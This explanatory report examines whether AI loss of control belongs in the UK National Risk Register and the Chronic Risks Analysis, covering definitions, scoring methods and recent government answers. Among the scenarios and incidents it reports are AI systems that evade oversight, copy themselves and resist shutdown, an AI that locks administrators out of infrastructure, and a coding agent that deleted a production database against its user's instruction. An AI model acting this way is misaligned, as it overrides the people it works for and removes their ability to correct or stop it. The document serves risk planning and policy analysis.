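# AI loss of control in national risk registers and emergency planning

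## What national risk registers do and what AI loss of control means

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it judges serious enough to plan for nationally, such as pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Governments usually give each emergency one score for likelihood and another for how much harm it would do. Ministries use the list to decide what to prepare for. Where a government publishes a version of it, local emergency services, businesses and charities can also use it to plan.

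AI loss of control is a newer subject for this kind of planning. The phrase means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only by accepting very great losses, or not at all. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised the worry long ago, and it was on the agenda at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted for governments and AI companies. Whether it belongs on a risk register depends partly on what registers are for and on which of several meanings the phrase is given.

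### From risk assessment to emergency plan

The United Kingdom is a convenient example because it describes its own system in some detail. The government assesses the most serious risks to the country and its overseas interests in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026.

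The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report that appeared the same day, describes how a risk enters the register. Officials consult experts across government, the scientific community and the emergency professions about which risks to include. Each risk has an owner, called the lead government department, which is the ministry that handles the subject day to day. The department estimates how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do, using a scenario it develops with outside experts. Panels of specialists, each with an independent chair, then challenge these estimates. If the emergency happens, the same department leads the response.

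The scenarios then feed into the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which the government uses to measure its readiness. Much of this work concerns common consequences, the effects that many emergencies share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line, so planners can prepare for power cuts without knowing the cause. In an internal exercise called the National Capabilities Assessment, officials check whether the country's response capabilities (23 in 2026) could cope with the scenarios.

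The next step is planning. The Amber Book, the government's general crisis manual, sets out who does what in any emergency that affects the whole system of government. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government describes the manual as the basis for internal operational plans, one for each catastrophic risk, that divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Exercises test these arrangements. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise so far, took place over three core days, and its early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026.

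Inclusion in the register gives a risk an owner, a scenario and a score, and makes it a candidate for exercises. The Cabinet Office wrote in the register's 2023 edition that its scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". An entry also does not come with a budget or a new law. Britain's framework for crisis response rests on a separate statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and departments have to obtain money for prevention by the usual routes.

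Including a risk in the register also does not guarantee that the government has prepared for the right thing. Before Covid-19, officials had a worst-case pandemic scenario, but they had modelled it on influenza. The Cabinet Office now says its approach covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. How a risk's owner writes the scenario can matter as much as whether the register includes the risk, and for AI, the scenario is the part people agree on least.

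### How registers describe a risk

The *reasonable worst-case scenario* is the worst plausible form of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes two weeks of flooding in a large urban area and several weeks without services such as electricity and telecommunications.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page defines *likelihood* as the chance that this scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. The score therefore covers only the two-week urban disaster, not the river floods that happen somewhere in Britain in most years. The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster.

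*Impact* is the scale of the harm, and the UK method considers seven kinds: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences mainly determine the score. In the flood, deaths would count under human welfare and the weeks without power under essential services. The method scores both likelihood and impact from one to five.

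A flood is an *acute risk*, a discrete, time-limited event that needs an emergency response. Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes become able to survive the drugs used against them, is a *chronic risk*, a continuing challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It can also make an emergency worse, because an outbreak kills more people when the drugs no longer work. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* notes that chronic risks in general can raise both the likelihood and the impact of acute ones. The register covers acute risks, while the government uses a different method to assess chronic risks, including the evolving impact of artificial intelligence.

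### What counts as loss of control

The most widely used definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which follows a 2025 report commissioned by the 30 countries at the 2023 summit. The definition covers scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a system would need capabilities that let it undermine control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy it with enough access and permissions to do damage.

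The phrase "extremely costly" is more useful to an emergency planner than the 2025 edition's "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on the difference between costly recovery and impossible recovery. If recovery is possible, a government needs plans to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only sensible spending comes earlier, on making infrastructure hard for a rogue system to take over.

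*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. In the sudden kind, a system escapes its restrictions, copies itself to other machines and resists removal, all within hours or days. In the gradual kind, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate gives several reasons this might happen. AI decisions may become too opaque or too fast to supervise, people may trust automated answers too readily, and competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

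Many writers prefer to distinguish *active* loss of control, in which the AI system itself undermines oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people let oversight lapse. This distinction overlaps with the one between sudden and gradual loss of control, but they are not the same. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many AI agents that begin competing for resources such as energy or financial liquidity and exhaust them before anyone can intervene. This could happen within minutes even though none of the agents is trying to defeat its operators.

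The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its chapter on loss of control to the active form and discusses over-reliance elsewhere. Gruetzemacher uses the same definition word for word but includes gradual disempowerment under it, so people who quote that definition can mean different risks. Sudden loss of control looks like an acute risk and gradual loss of control looks like a chronic one, so a government that includes only one in its register has not assessed the other.

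Misuse differs from loss of control. If a criminal gets a model to write malware, the system is doing what that person wants and remains under their control. Chin accordingly classes the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an intentional, human risk. The two categories can overlap, however. Someone might instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or from a belief that AI systems should be freer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Such a case counts as loss of control if nobody can direct or stop the system afterwards, whatever the motive of the person who started it.

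Ordinary software failure is easier to separate from loss of control, at least at the extremes. In July 2024 a faulty update crashed computers around the world. The outage did great damage, and the UK register now has an entry for "digital resilience failure" that draws on it, but the software was not pursuing a goal or obstructing the engineers who repaired it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents at work inside the companies that build them, counts software faults and security lapses only where they plausibly help to bring about a state in which people can no longer check, reverse or halt what the agents do in time to prevent serious harm.

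*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws the line differently, arguing that people can lose control without any AI gaining it if AI causes enough disruption. On that view, a severe enough malfunction counts as loss of control even if the system never acts against anyone. The international report's definition is narrower because it requires a system that continues to operate beyond control.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

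Other definitions are looser still. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring some order to the definitions by grading events by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

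*Deviation* is the mildest degree, and Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This harmed the company, but the system was easy to stop.

*Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. One example is a scenario by researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time.

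*Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. This definition is narrower than the "impossible" branch of the international definition. Gruetzemacher observes that people might permanently lose control and survive, but matter little.

The grades are based on a literature review by Stix and colleagues, who found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works. Only 12 of the scenarios contained enough detail to estimate their economic cost. Eight of these were classed as bounded and four as strict. The researchers set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at a US government threshold for national-level events, about $1.4 billion in today's money. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, so the evidence is consistent with a line almost anywhere between those two figures.

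A bigger problem with the method is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so both axes of their chart show the same measurement. An AI system that nobody could remove from the internet but that did little damage would have no proper place on the chart, though it might well count as out of control under the international report's definition. The review also leaves out gradual disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain for a cost estimate. Still, the three names are useful because a register must at least distinguish a deleted database from a national emergency.

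### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of likelihood vary widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find catastrophic outcomes implausible, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others regard even human extinction as plausible. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The report, published in February 2026, judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates incidents in the summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. Past frequency is little help in estimating likelihood because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, no catastrophic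 case is on record. They add that there is no accepted method for splitting the path to such a case into steps with probabilities, and that tests of how AI systems tend to behave are too immature to supply the missing figures.

That makes it hard to apply a method that requires a percentage chance for a particular scenario. It also makes it hard to choose the scenario, since planners are supposed to discard highly unlikely variations and the experts disagree about which variations those are. An official who dismisses extinction as too unlikely would still have to decide what to do about the bounded cases, where hospitals stop working and people regain control slowly and at great expense. Governments have handled this in different ways, so the questions for each are which tests it applies to a risk of this kind and what follows from the result.

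## The UK National Risk Register and its tests for inclusion

The UK government publishes only one threshold that a risk must meet to enter the National Risk Register. The rest of the decision depends on a procedure in which someone proposes the risk, and a department takes it on and writes a scenario that specialists can check and score. A risk can drop out at any of these stages without anyone formally rejecting it. AI loss of control had no entry in the 2025 register, and the government did not announce one in 2026.

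### From proposal to publication

Many groups propose risks for the register. For the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), they included the devolved governments, universities and industry. People outside these groups can lobby for an addition. Berry's *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (2026) reports that in April 2026 four MPs asked two parliamentary committee chairs and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister, to add certain risks from the UK's lack of digital sovereignty, which is roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on. The additions that the government announced three months later do not include a risk called digital sovereignty, but two of them concern data infrastructure.

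The risk then needs a department or other government body to own it, as it did under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The lack of an owner, which could happen when several ministries share a subject, is probably not what has kept AI loss of control out of the register. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, said in the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The department is therefore an obvious candidate to own the risk.

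The owner of each risk writes its reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released some of the guidance that owners received from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that used to run the assessment. The Secretariat asked owners for a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, supported by background information such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Every owner had to submit a worst case, because scores could not be usefully compared if one department submitted its best case and another its worst.

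Each risk has one scenario by default, but its owner adds more when a different version of the risk would do substantially different harm or need significantly different planning. Flooding, for example, has separate coastal, river and surface water scenarios. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, which the UK Government counts as 95 risks in its guide.

Specialists then review the submission. They correct or add information, look for areas of uncertainty, help to resolve inconsistent impact scores and point out long-term trends. The reviewers for 2026 included people from charities, local services, industry and universities, a mix the government says was partly meant to avoid groupthink. A separate panel considers whether an emergency would create new vulnerabilities or worsen existing inequalities.

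In the public register, officials group a number of the most sensitive risks by theme and plot only the average of their scores, so a single dot for cyber attacks on infrastructure represents several scenarios. The 2026 guide says the government does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. A risk missing from the public register might therefore still be in the classified assessment. Jarvis pointed to other documents and did not claim that this was the case for AI loss of control.

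### How officials score likelihood and impact

The table gives the likelihood bands, which are the same in 2025 and 2026, and the impact thresholds from the 2025 edition.

| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
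| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The small overlaps in the casualty bands are in the original.

Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh whether a person or state intends to carry one out and has the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. They express the result as a percentage with a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to attach numbers to words. The three lowest scores all count as a "remote chance" on this yardstick, while the top score covers everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain". The scores therefore separate rare events much more finely than common ones, which suits the register because the government considers everything in it relatively unlikely.

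The method for attacks has some relevance to AI because it does not depend on counting past cases. An analyst can estimate the percentage likelihood of an attack that nobody has attempted if there is evidence about the attacker and the target.

The score also depends on the length of the assessment period, which is five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones. An event with a constant 0.3% chance of happening each year has about a 0.6% chance (1 − 0.997²) of happening at least once in two years, which scores two, and about a 1.5% chance (1 − 0.997⁵) over five years, which scores three. Classifying a risk as malicious can therefore lower its score by a point even though its annual probability is the same. Most entries are clearly malicious or non-malicious, but an AI system that works against its operators is not clearly either, and the published method has no rule for such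 a case.

The method that the government published in 2025 applies a two-year period only to malicious risks, and its method chapter sets no minimum likelihood. The lowest likelihood band covers anything under 0.2%, or one in 500, so an event with a chance of one in 100,000 would score one. Officials do discard "highly unlikely variations" when they write a scenario, but they do not publicly attach a number to the phrase. Some writing on AI policy repeats a stricter rule, that the assessment excludes anything more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000. Those limits may come from an earlier version of the method or from unpublished guidance.

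The assessment still covers only the next five years. A disaster that could first happen in eight years therefore gets the lowest likelihood score, however probable it is later on. This limit matters more for AI than for floods. The next five years of flooding will resemble the last five, but the AI systems that exist at the end of the period may be very different from those the assessors can examine at the start.

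Impact is more complicated because the seven dimensions cover very different harms. Human welfare includes evacuation and mental illness as well as deaths. Behavioural impact includes public outrage, and security includes effects on the police, the armed forces, the border and the criminal justice system. Departments score each dimension from zero to five according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the results into one number. They concentrate on harm within the UK, even when the event starts abroad. The thresholds in the table are only examples. The register has no equivalent figures for harms such as lost hospital services or damage to international relations, so an outsider can check a score for deaths or money but has to guess at much of the rest.

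Each step up the scale multiplies deaths by about five and costs by about ten, but the top band is open-ended. An accident that kills 1,100 people scores five for deaths, the same as a pandemic that kills several hundred thousand or an event that causes human extinction. This may be tolerable for listing emergencies that would stretch the country's services to the limit. But it is a serious defect if anyone uses the scores to set spending on prevention, because the worst forms of AI loss of control would look no worse than a large industrial accident.

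Owners also give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the result. On the chart for each risk, lines extending from the dot show the uncertainty. Weak evidence makes these lines longer, but it does not necessarily keep a risk out of the register.

Even a familiar risk's score can change a great deal. The failure of water infrastructure moved from the lowest impact row (minor) in the 2025 matrix to the highest (catastrophic) in the next edition, in 2026, after further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. A first score for an AI scenario would deserve at least as much caution.

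### What a risk needs in practice

The register explicitly requires a risk to have a substantial effect on the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. This bar is lower than it sounds, since the 2025 matrix includes some risks with an impact score of one, such as an earthquake and an outbreak of the plant pest *Xylella fastidiosa*. A score of one corresponds to millions of pounds. Stix and colleagues set their threshold for bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, so an AI event of that size would easily meet the register's requirement.

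The risk must also be a discrete event that may need an emergency response. The government excludes chronic risks from the register because it manages them mainly by changing strategy and policy, and because estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, lasting problems. However, many subjects pose both acute and chronic risks. The list of chronic risks in the 2025 edition includes changes in terrorism and in cyber security threats, state threats, animal disease and plant pests, and the register has acute entries for all of these. The government can therefore treat AI as a chronic risk and still write an acute AI scenario.

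The distinction between emergencies and long-running problems is not always clear. The 2026 additions include interference in democracy, which can go on for years below the level of an emergency. If officials could describe that as an event, they could presumably do the same for some forms of AI loss of control.

A scenario must be definite enough to score, but its cause can be unknown. The pandemic entry, for example, includes "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a possible future pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. Officials could not describe the pathogen, so they specified the consequences instead, assuming that up to 50% of the population develops symptoms. They rated the scenario's impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%. An entry also does not need an exact precedent. The register includes a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or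 its allies, although no such nuclear exchange has ever taken place.

These examples weaken the argument that AI loss of control is too novel to include, but the risk would still be difficult to assess. Past pandemics give some idea of how often new ones occur and how long they last, and decades of research on nuclear weapons provide a basis for estimating their effects. For AI loss of control, assessors would have to assume how capable the system is, what it can access and how long people take to stop it. Depending on those assumptions, the estimated impact could range from a few days of disruption to a catastrophe.

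Finally, the government wrote in 2025 that it aims to include a representative set of the risks the country could face, rather than every one, so that planners can prepare for common consequences whatever the cause. Officials therefore have a reason to leave out a risk if they think another entry already covers its consequences.

They apply this rule loosely, though. The 2025 edition has one entry for a conventional attack on gas infrastructure and another for a cyber attack on it, and the same pair for electricity, fuel supply and civil nuclear sites. A household without electricity would notice little difference between the two kinds of attack, but they are presumably listed separately because they differ considerably for the people who have to prevent them or repair the damage.

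### AI in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) treats AI as a chronic risk. Its foreword names AI as a technology that is transforming the world and bringing both opportunities and risks. The register covers chronic risks in a short passage at the end of its chapter on method, separate from the summaries of individual emergencies. This arrangement followed a recommendation by the Royal Academy of Engineering, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. Joan Cordiner, a professor of process engineering at Sheffield, led the review.

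The UK Government published the next edition on 16 January 2025, with only a few lines on AI. Officials wrote that they were examining AI and that advances in it had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", such as an increase in misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Neither example closely resembles loss of human control over an AI system. The edition's table of key changes since 2023 has eleven entries, on subjects such as wildfires, oil trade routes and cyber attacks on hospitals, but none on AI.

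AI is more prominent in the material published with the 2026 edition, but mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. In its guide, the UK Government wrote that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and lowering the barrier for new attackers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the press release for the new edition, linked the new cyber entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. In its progress report on resilience, the Cabinet Office put AI under longer-term challenges and mentioned the economy, jobs, social trust and deepfakes. All these passages concern people using AI or society adapting to it, and none describes an emergency caused by an AI system acting outside anyone's control.

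The guide does bring AI into the register through other risks. Whenever officials update the assessment, the owner of each risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events, interact with them or make them worse. A department that owns a cyber attack scenario therefore has to consider how AI affects it. This works well when people use AI as a tool, but less well for loss of control, because there may be no attacker and no existing entry whose owner would think to consider it.

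The official accounts of what was new in 2026 do not quite agree. The guide has seven additions:

- digital resilience failure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- interference in democracy
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

The Cabinet Office's press release also gave the number as seven, but it named a cyber attack on police systems, which is not on the guide's list. Combining the two lists makes eight, but the totals fit seven better. There were 89 risks in 2025, the government removed one (disruption to Russian gas supplies), and seven additions bring the number to 95, assuming that officials counted the same way both times. The guide's criminal justice entry and the press release's police entry may describe the same risk.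 *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, mentions the police attack but not the criminal justice disruption, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. None of these lists includes loss of control.

### Why digital failure entered and loss of control did not

The nearest thing to an official explanation is Jarvis's answer on 25 February 2026 to an MP who asked whether the next edition would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks under review to ensure they are the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers it, and that the technology department's register includes loss of control. He did not answer yes or no, or say that loss of control had failed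 any particular test.

The risks that were added had recent precedents. The digital resilience failure scenario draws on the July 2024 outage that affected customers of the security company CrowdStrike, and the scenario of a cyber attack on water infrastructure reflects reported attacks on the water sector. In both cases officials could study what had failed, how quickly and for how long, then scale the event up to a worst case. In the guide's matrix, digital resilience failure has a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of four ("significant"). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

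When the government was preparing the 2026 edition, there was no catastrophic case of AI loss of control to scale up, and experts disagreed about whether one was possible. A department might reasonably have concluded that specialists would reject its scenario at review. The other AI documents would have made it easier not to pursue the matter. This is an inference from the method and the minister's answer, but it fits what the government added and left out.

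A defender of the decision could also argue that the register mainly lists effects, whereas a separate AI entry would add a cause. If an AI system disabled hospitals and telephone networks, patients would need the same help as after a cyber attack or a faulty update. The register already has entries on lost communications, failed data infrastructure and a national power outage, and the government builds general capabilities to respond to all of them.

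The argument is sound for ambulances and generators, but weaker for the part of the response that deals with the cause. Engineers who repair a faulty update can assume that the software will not try to stop them. If an AI system copies itself to other machines and resists removal, they have to find every copy and perhaps switch off services that people need, without knowing whether any copies remain. Human attackers can also resist, but a government can identify, deter, negotiate with or arrest them. Those measures are of little use against software that no one controls any longer.

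The government adds a scenario for a risk when that scenario would need significantly different planning, which is why flooding has three. This rule seems to favour adding a scenario for AI loss of control, at least for the bounded kind, in which people can eventually regain control, though with heavy losses. The strongest reason against adding one is that it is hard to agree on how likely it is and how large it would be. But the register has ways of handling that difficulty, such as long uncertainty lines and scenarios like disease X that specify the consequences and leave the cause open. Officials could reasonably decide either way, and the public would benefit from knowing which reason decided the matter.

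An entry on AI loss of control would mainly have an effect inside Whitehall, where an owner would have to write and defend the scenario. Its effect outside government may be limited. The BCI found that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for future threats. Pandemics have one of the highest combined scores in the UK register, but only 3.4% of the BCI's respondents named them as a top concern for the next five to ten years. Many of the same respondents named AI without any prompting from the register.

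### The influenza plan and other criticisms

The method's best-known failure is the influenza-based pandemic scenario, which stayed in the register until 2023. According to the UK Government's explanation in the 2025 edition, any new airborne germ would share important features with influenza. It would pass quickly between people close together, it would travel fast, and there would be few easy countermeasures at the start. Officials therefore assumed that plans for influenza and other respiratory diseases would overlap considerably.

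Before Covid-19, the UK had planned for a representative pandemic risk, which turned out to have too little in common with the actual pandemic. In its first report, in July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and consider a wider range. The government says it now uses several varied scenarios where appropriate, and updates or adds risks when new evidence appears.

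The lesson applies to the argument that existing entries cover AI loss of control. Planners who use a cyber attack or an outage as a stand-in assume that the differences will not matter much in a crisis. They may be right, but a similar assumption about influenza also looked reasonable. A modest test would be to write an AI scenario, work through the response and see where the cyber plan stops being useful. That would be worth doing even if the scenario never entered the register.

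Other critics have objected to how the assessment selects risks. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* as too secretive and weak on both chronic risks and unlikely events with extreme consequences. The review by the Royal Academy of Engineering then led to several changes in the 2023 edition. According to the University of Sheffield, the government declassified more information than ever before, separated out the chronic risks, and added variations of the worst case where these need different or additional planning.

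For AI, these changes had mixed effects. Greater openness lets readers see that loss of control is missing and ask why, and an AI version of an existing emergency would fit naturally among the variations. But separating out chronic risks also let officials move the whole subject of AI to another document, and a minister asked about a sudden AI emergency can now reply that AI is covered there. The reviewers' distinction makes sense for climate change, where the slow process is analysed separately while the floods and heatwaves it causes remain in the register. The government has not yet divided AI this way, except for people's use of AI in attacks.

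Critics also complained about the pace of revision. *UK risk register digest* (Rowe) published a review of the 2023 edition by Robert Hall, who has written a book on resilience. The review noted that three years had passed since the previous edition. The 2023 edition was based on a classified assessment that officials had completed in 2022, so parts were already out of date when it was published. The government has since moved to what it calls a dynamic process, in which departments can reassess a risk or add a new one whenever the evidence changes. The 2025 edition was the first to use this process.

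The public register still comes out at intervals, with 17 months between the 2023 and 2025 editions and 18 months between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Under the dynamic process, officials could add AI loss of control to the classified assessment well before the next public edition, and people outside government might not know until then. Slow updating is therefore no longer much of an excuse for not having an AI scenario, though officials would still have to decide what the scenario should contain.

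The most recent criticism, in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), is that current plans are largely out of date because they deal with one crisis at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack. The committee wanted plans for emergencies that happen at once or trigger each other, and more attention to prevention. A severe AI loss of control could well cause such emergencies, since a system that spreads through shared networks might disrupt hospitals, banks and transport on the same day.

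The government had already addressed part of this point. Asked in March about simultaneous extreme weather, cyber attacks and supply chain failures, Jarvis (2026) said in *National Security* that policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. But the minister was describing how officials assess risks, while the committee was criticising the plans that follow. Officials may recognise that one emergency can cause another and still plan for them separately.

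## The UK Chronic Risks Analysis and the decision to treat AI as a long-term risk

When MPs ask about AI emergencies, the government replies in part that the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) covers AI. The CRA is a companion to the National Risk Register for slow-moving problems, and it has a four-page entry on AI. That entry does not mention loss of control, whether sudden or gradual, so the reply does not address the danger the MPs have in mind.

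### Why the government took chronic risks out of the register

The 2020 edition of the register covered chronic risks alongside emergencies. Officials dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022, and so from the 2023 public edition, which has the same structure. The UK Government's *About the National Risk Register* says officials wanted to make the register more usable for emergency planners, its main readers, by giving them a list of events that might need an emergency response. The government promised a separate assessment for chronic risks.

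The other reason was that likelihood scores don't work well for lasting problems. Climate change is already happening, so the chance of it happening within five years is 100%, which doesn't help planners.

Officials did not sort risks by how much harm they do. Serious and organised crime had an entry in the 2020 register but became a chronic risk in the next edition, although the UK Government estimated that it cost at least £37 billion a year. A single event that cost as much would get the register's highest economic score.

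AI was added to the register during this reorganisation. Tech Monitor reported that the 2023 edition was the first to include it, although the register describes AI as one of several chronic risks carried over from earlier editions. If Tech Monitor was right, AI went directly into the chronic group and never had a scored entry that officials could later remove.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, pointed out in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that the register did not list AI among its acute risks, even though officials had written that AI's implications were both chronic and acute. CLTR's examples of acute effects were accidents, cyber attacks and misinformation that AI makes worse, so it was not asking for a loss-of-control scenario. It also wanted the promised assessment of chronic risks to include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

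The UK Government published that assessment, the CRA, nearly two years later, on 8 July 2025. In January 2025 it was still classified, and the register listed only the titles of the risks.

### How the CRA differs from the register

The Cabinet Office produced the Chronic Risks Analysis with the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. After consulting departments, the devolved governments and outside experts, they chose 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The public version has entries for 25 of them, because the government withheld the entry on end-to-end encryption while it was still reviewing the analysis.

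Officials gathered published evidence on each risk and asked specialists in government and universities to challenge it. They then described how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where none existed, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

The Chronic Risks Analysis describes each risk in writing, with no score for likelihood or impact and no reasonable worst-case scenario. Each entry defines the risk, summarises the evidence, and gives examples of vulnerabilities and of measures that might help. It then sets out short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties, and a diagram shows how the risk connects to others. The measures are illustrative, and officials warn that some may not be current policy.

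The CRA also explains how organisations can use it. A group picks several chronic risks, possibly at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. The group traces the possible consequences up to 20 years ahead, then decides what to change. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), and attacks increase while companies cannot hire enough people to defend themselves.

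This approach is good for finding unexpected connections, and it allows for developments well beyond the register's five-year limit. It is less useful for deciding how many generators or hospital beds to have ready. The instructions encourage people to begin without rejecting any idea as too improbable, but they also warn groups against concentrating on utopian or dystopian futures, on the grounds that the real one will probably be mixed. A group that follows this advice will tend towards the middle of the range, whereas the register's method is to look for the worst plausible case.

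### What the AI entry contains

The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general models. Officials attributed the rapid progress of these models to better machine learning techniques, more computing power and very large sets of training data. They wrote that the computing power used for training was doubling every three to four months, a figure from a government review published in 2023. They added that a few large companies dominate the market because they have the data and computers.

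The harms cover a lot of ground:

- biased or harmful outputs, with particular effects on vulnerable groups
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by inserting harmful training data
- breaches of privacy and copyright
- disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse material
- job losses, lower tax revenue and greater global inequality
- higher energy consumption

In the short term, officials expected AI-generated disinformation to reduce trust in government and the media, and open-source models to help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs AI would destroy or create, and whether an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. The entry gives no dates for either period. The diagram links AI to five other chronic risks, including fraud and the dominance of global technology companies, and to two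 acute risks: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The entry lists three measures as examples of mitigation. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and advises on their risks. The NHS AI Lab was set up to bring health services together with universities and technology companies. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024, works with universities, industry and the intelligence agencies on cyber resilience. The entry includes no measure for stopping or containing an AI system that people can no longer control.

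The Chronic Risks Analysis comes closest to loss of control in the definition, which notes that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The definition also refers to serious and novel security risks identified in the government's 2025 National Security Strategy, but doesn't describe them. Everywhere else, the harm comes from people who misuse AI, flaws in its data or outputs, or society's difficulty in adapting to it.

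The entry leaves out sudden loss of control, which is understandable because the CRA is for chronic risks. The omission of gradual loss of control is harder to explain, because a slow handover of decisions to machines is the kind of continuing challenge the CRA exists to describe. The entry discusses automation only as a question of employment and tax, and does not address whether managers or officials could still check and reverse the machines' decisions. It has room for copyright and energy use, so lack of space does not convincingly explain the omission.

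### The minister's answer of 25 February 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis cited three documents in reply, but only the technology department's own AI risk register contains such scenarios, and it is outside the national system.

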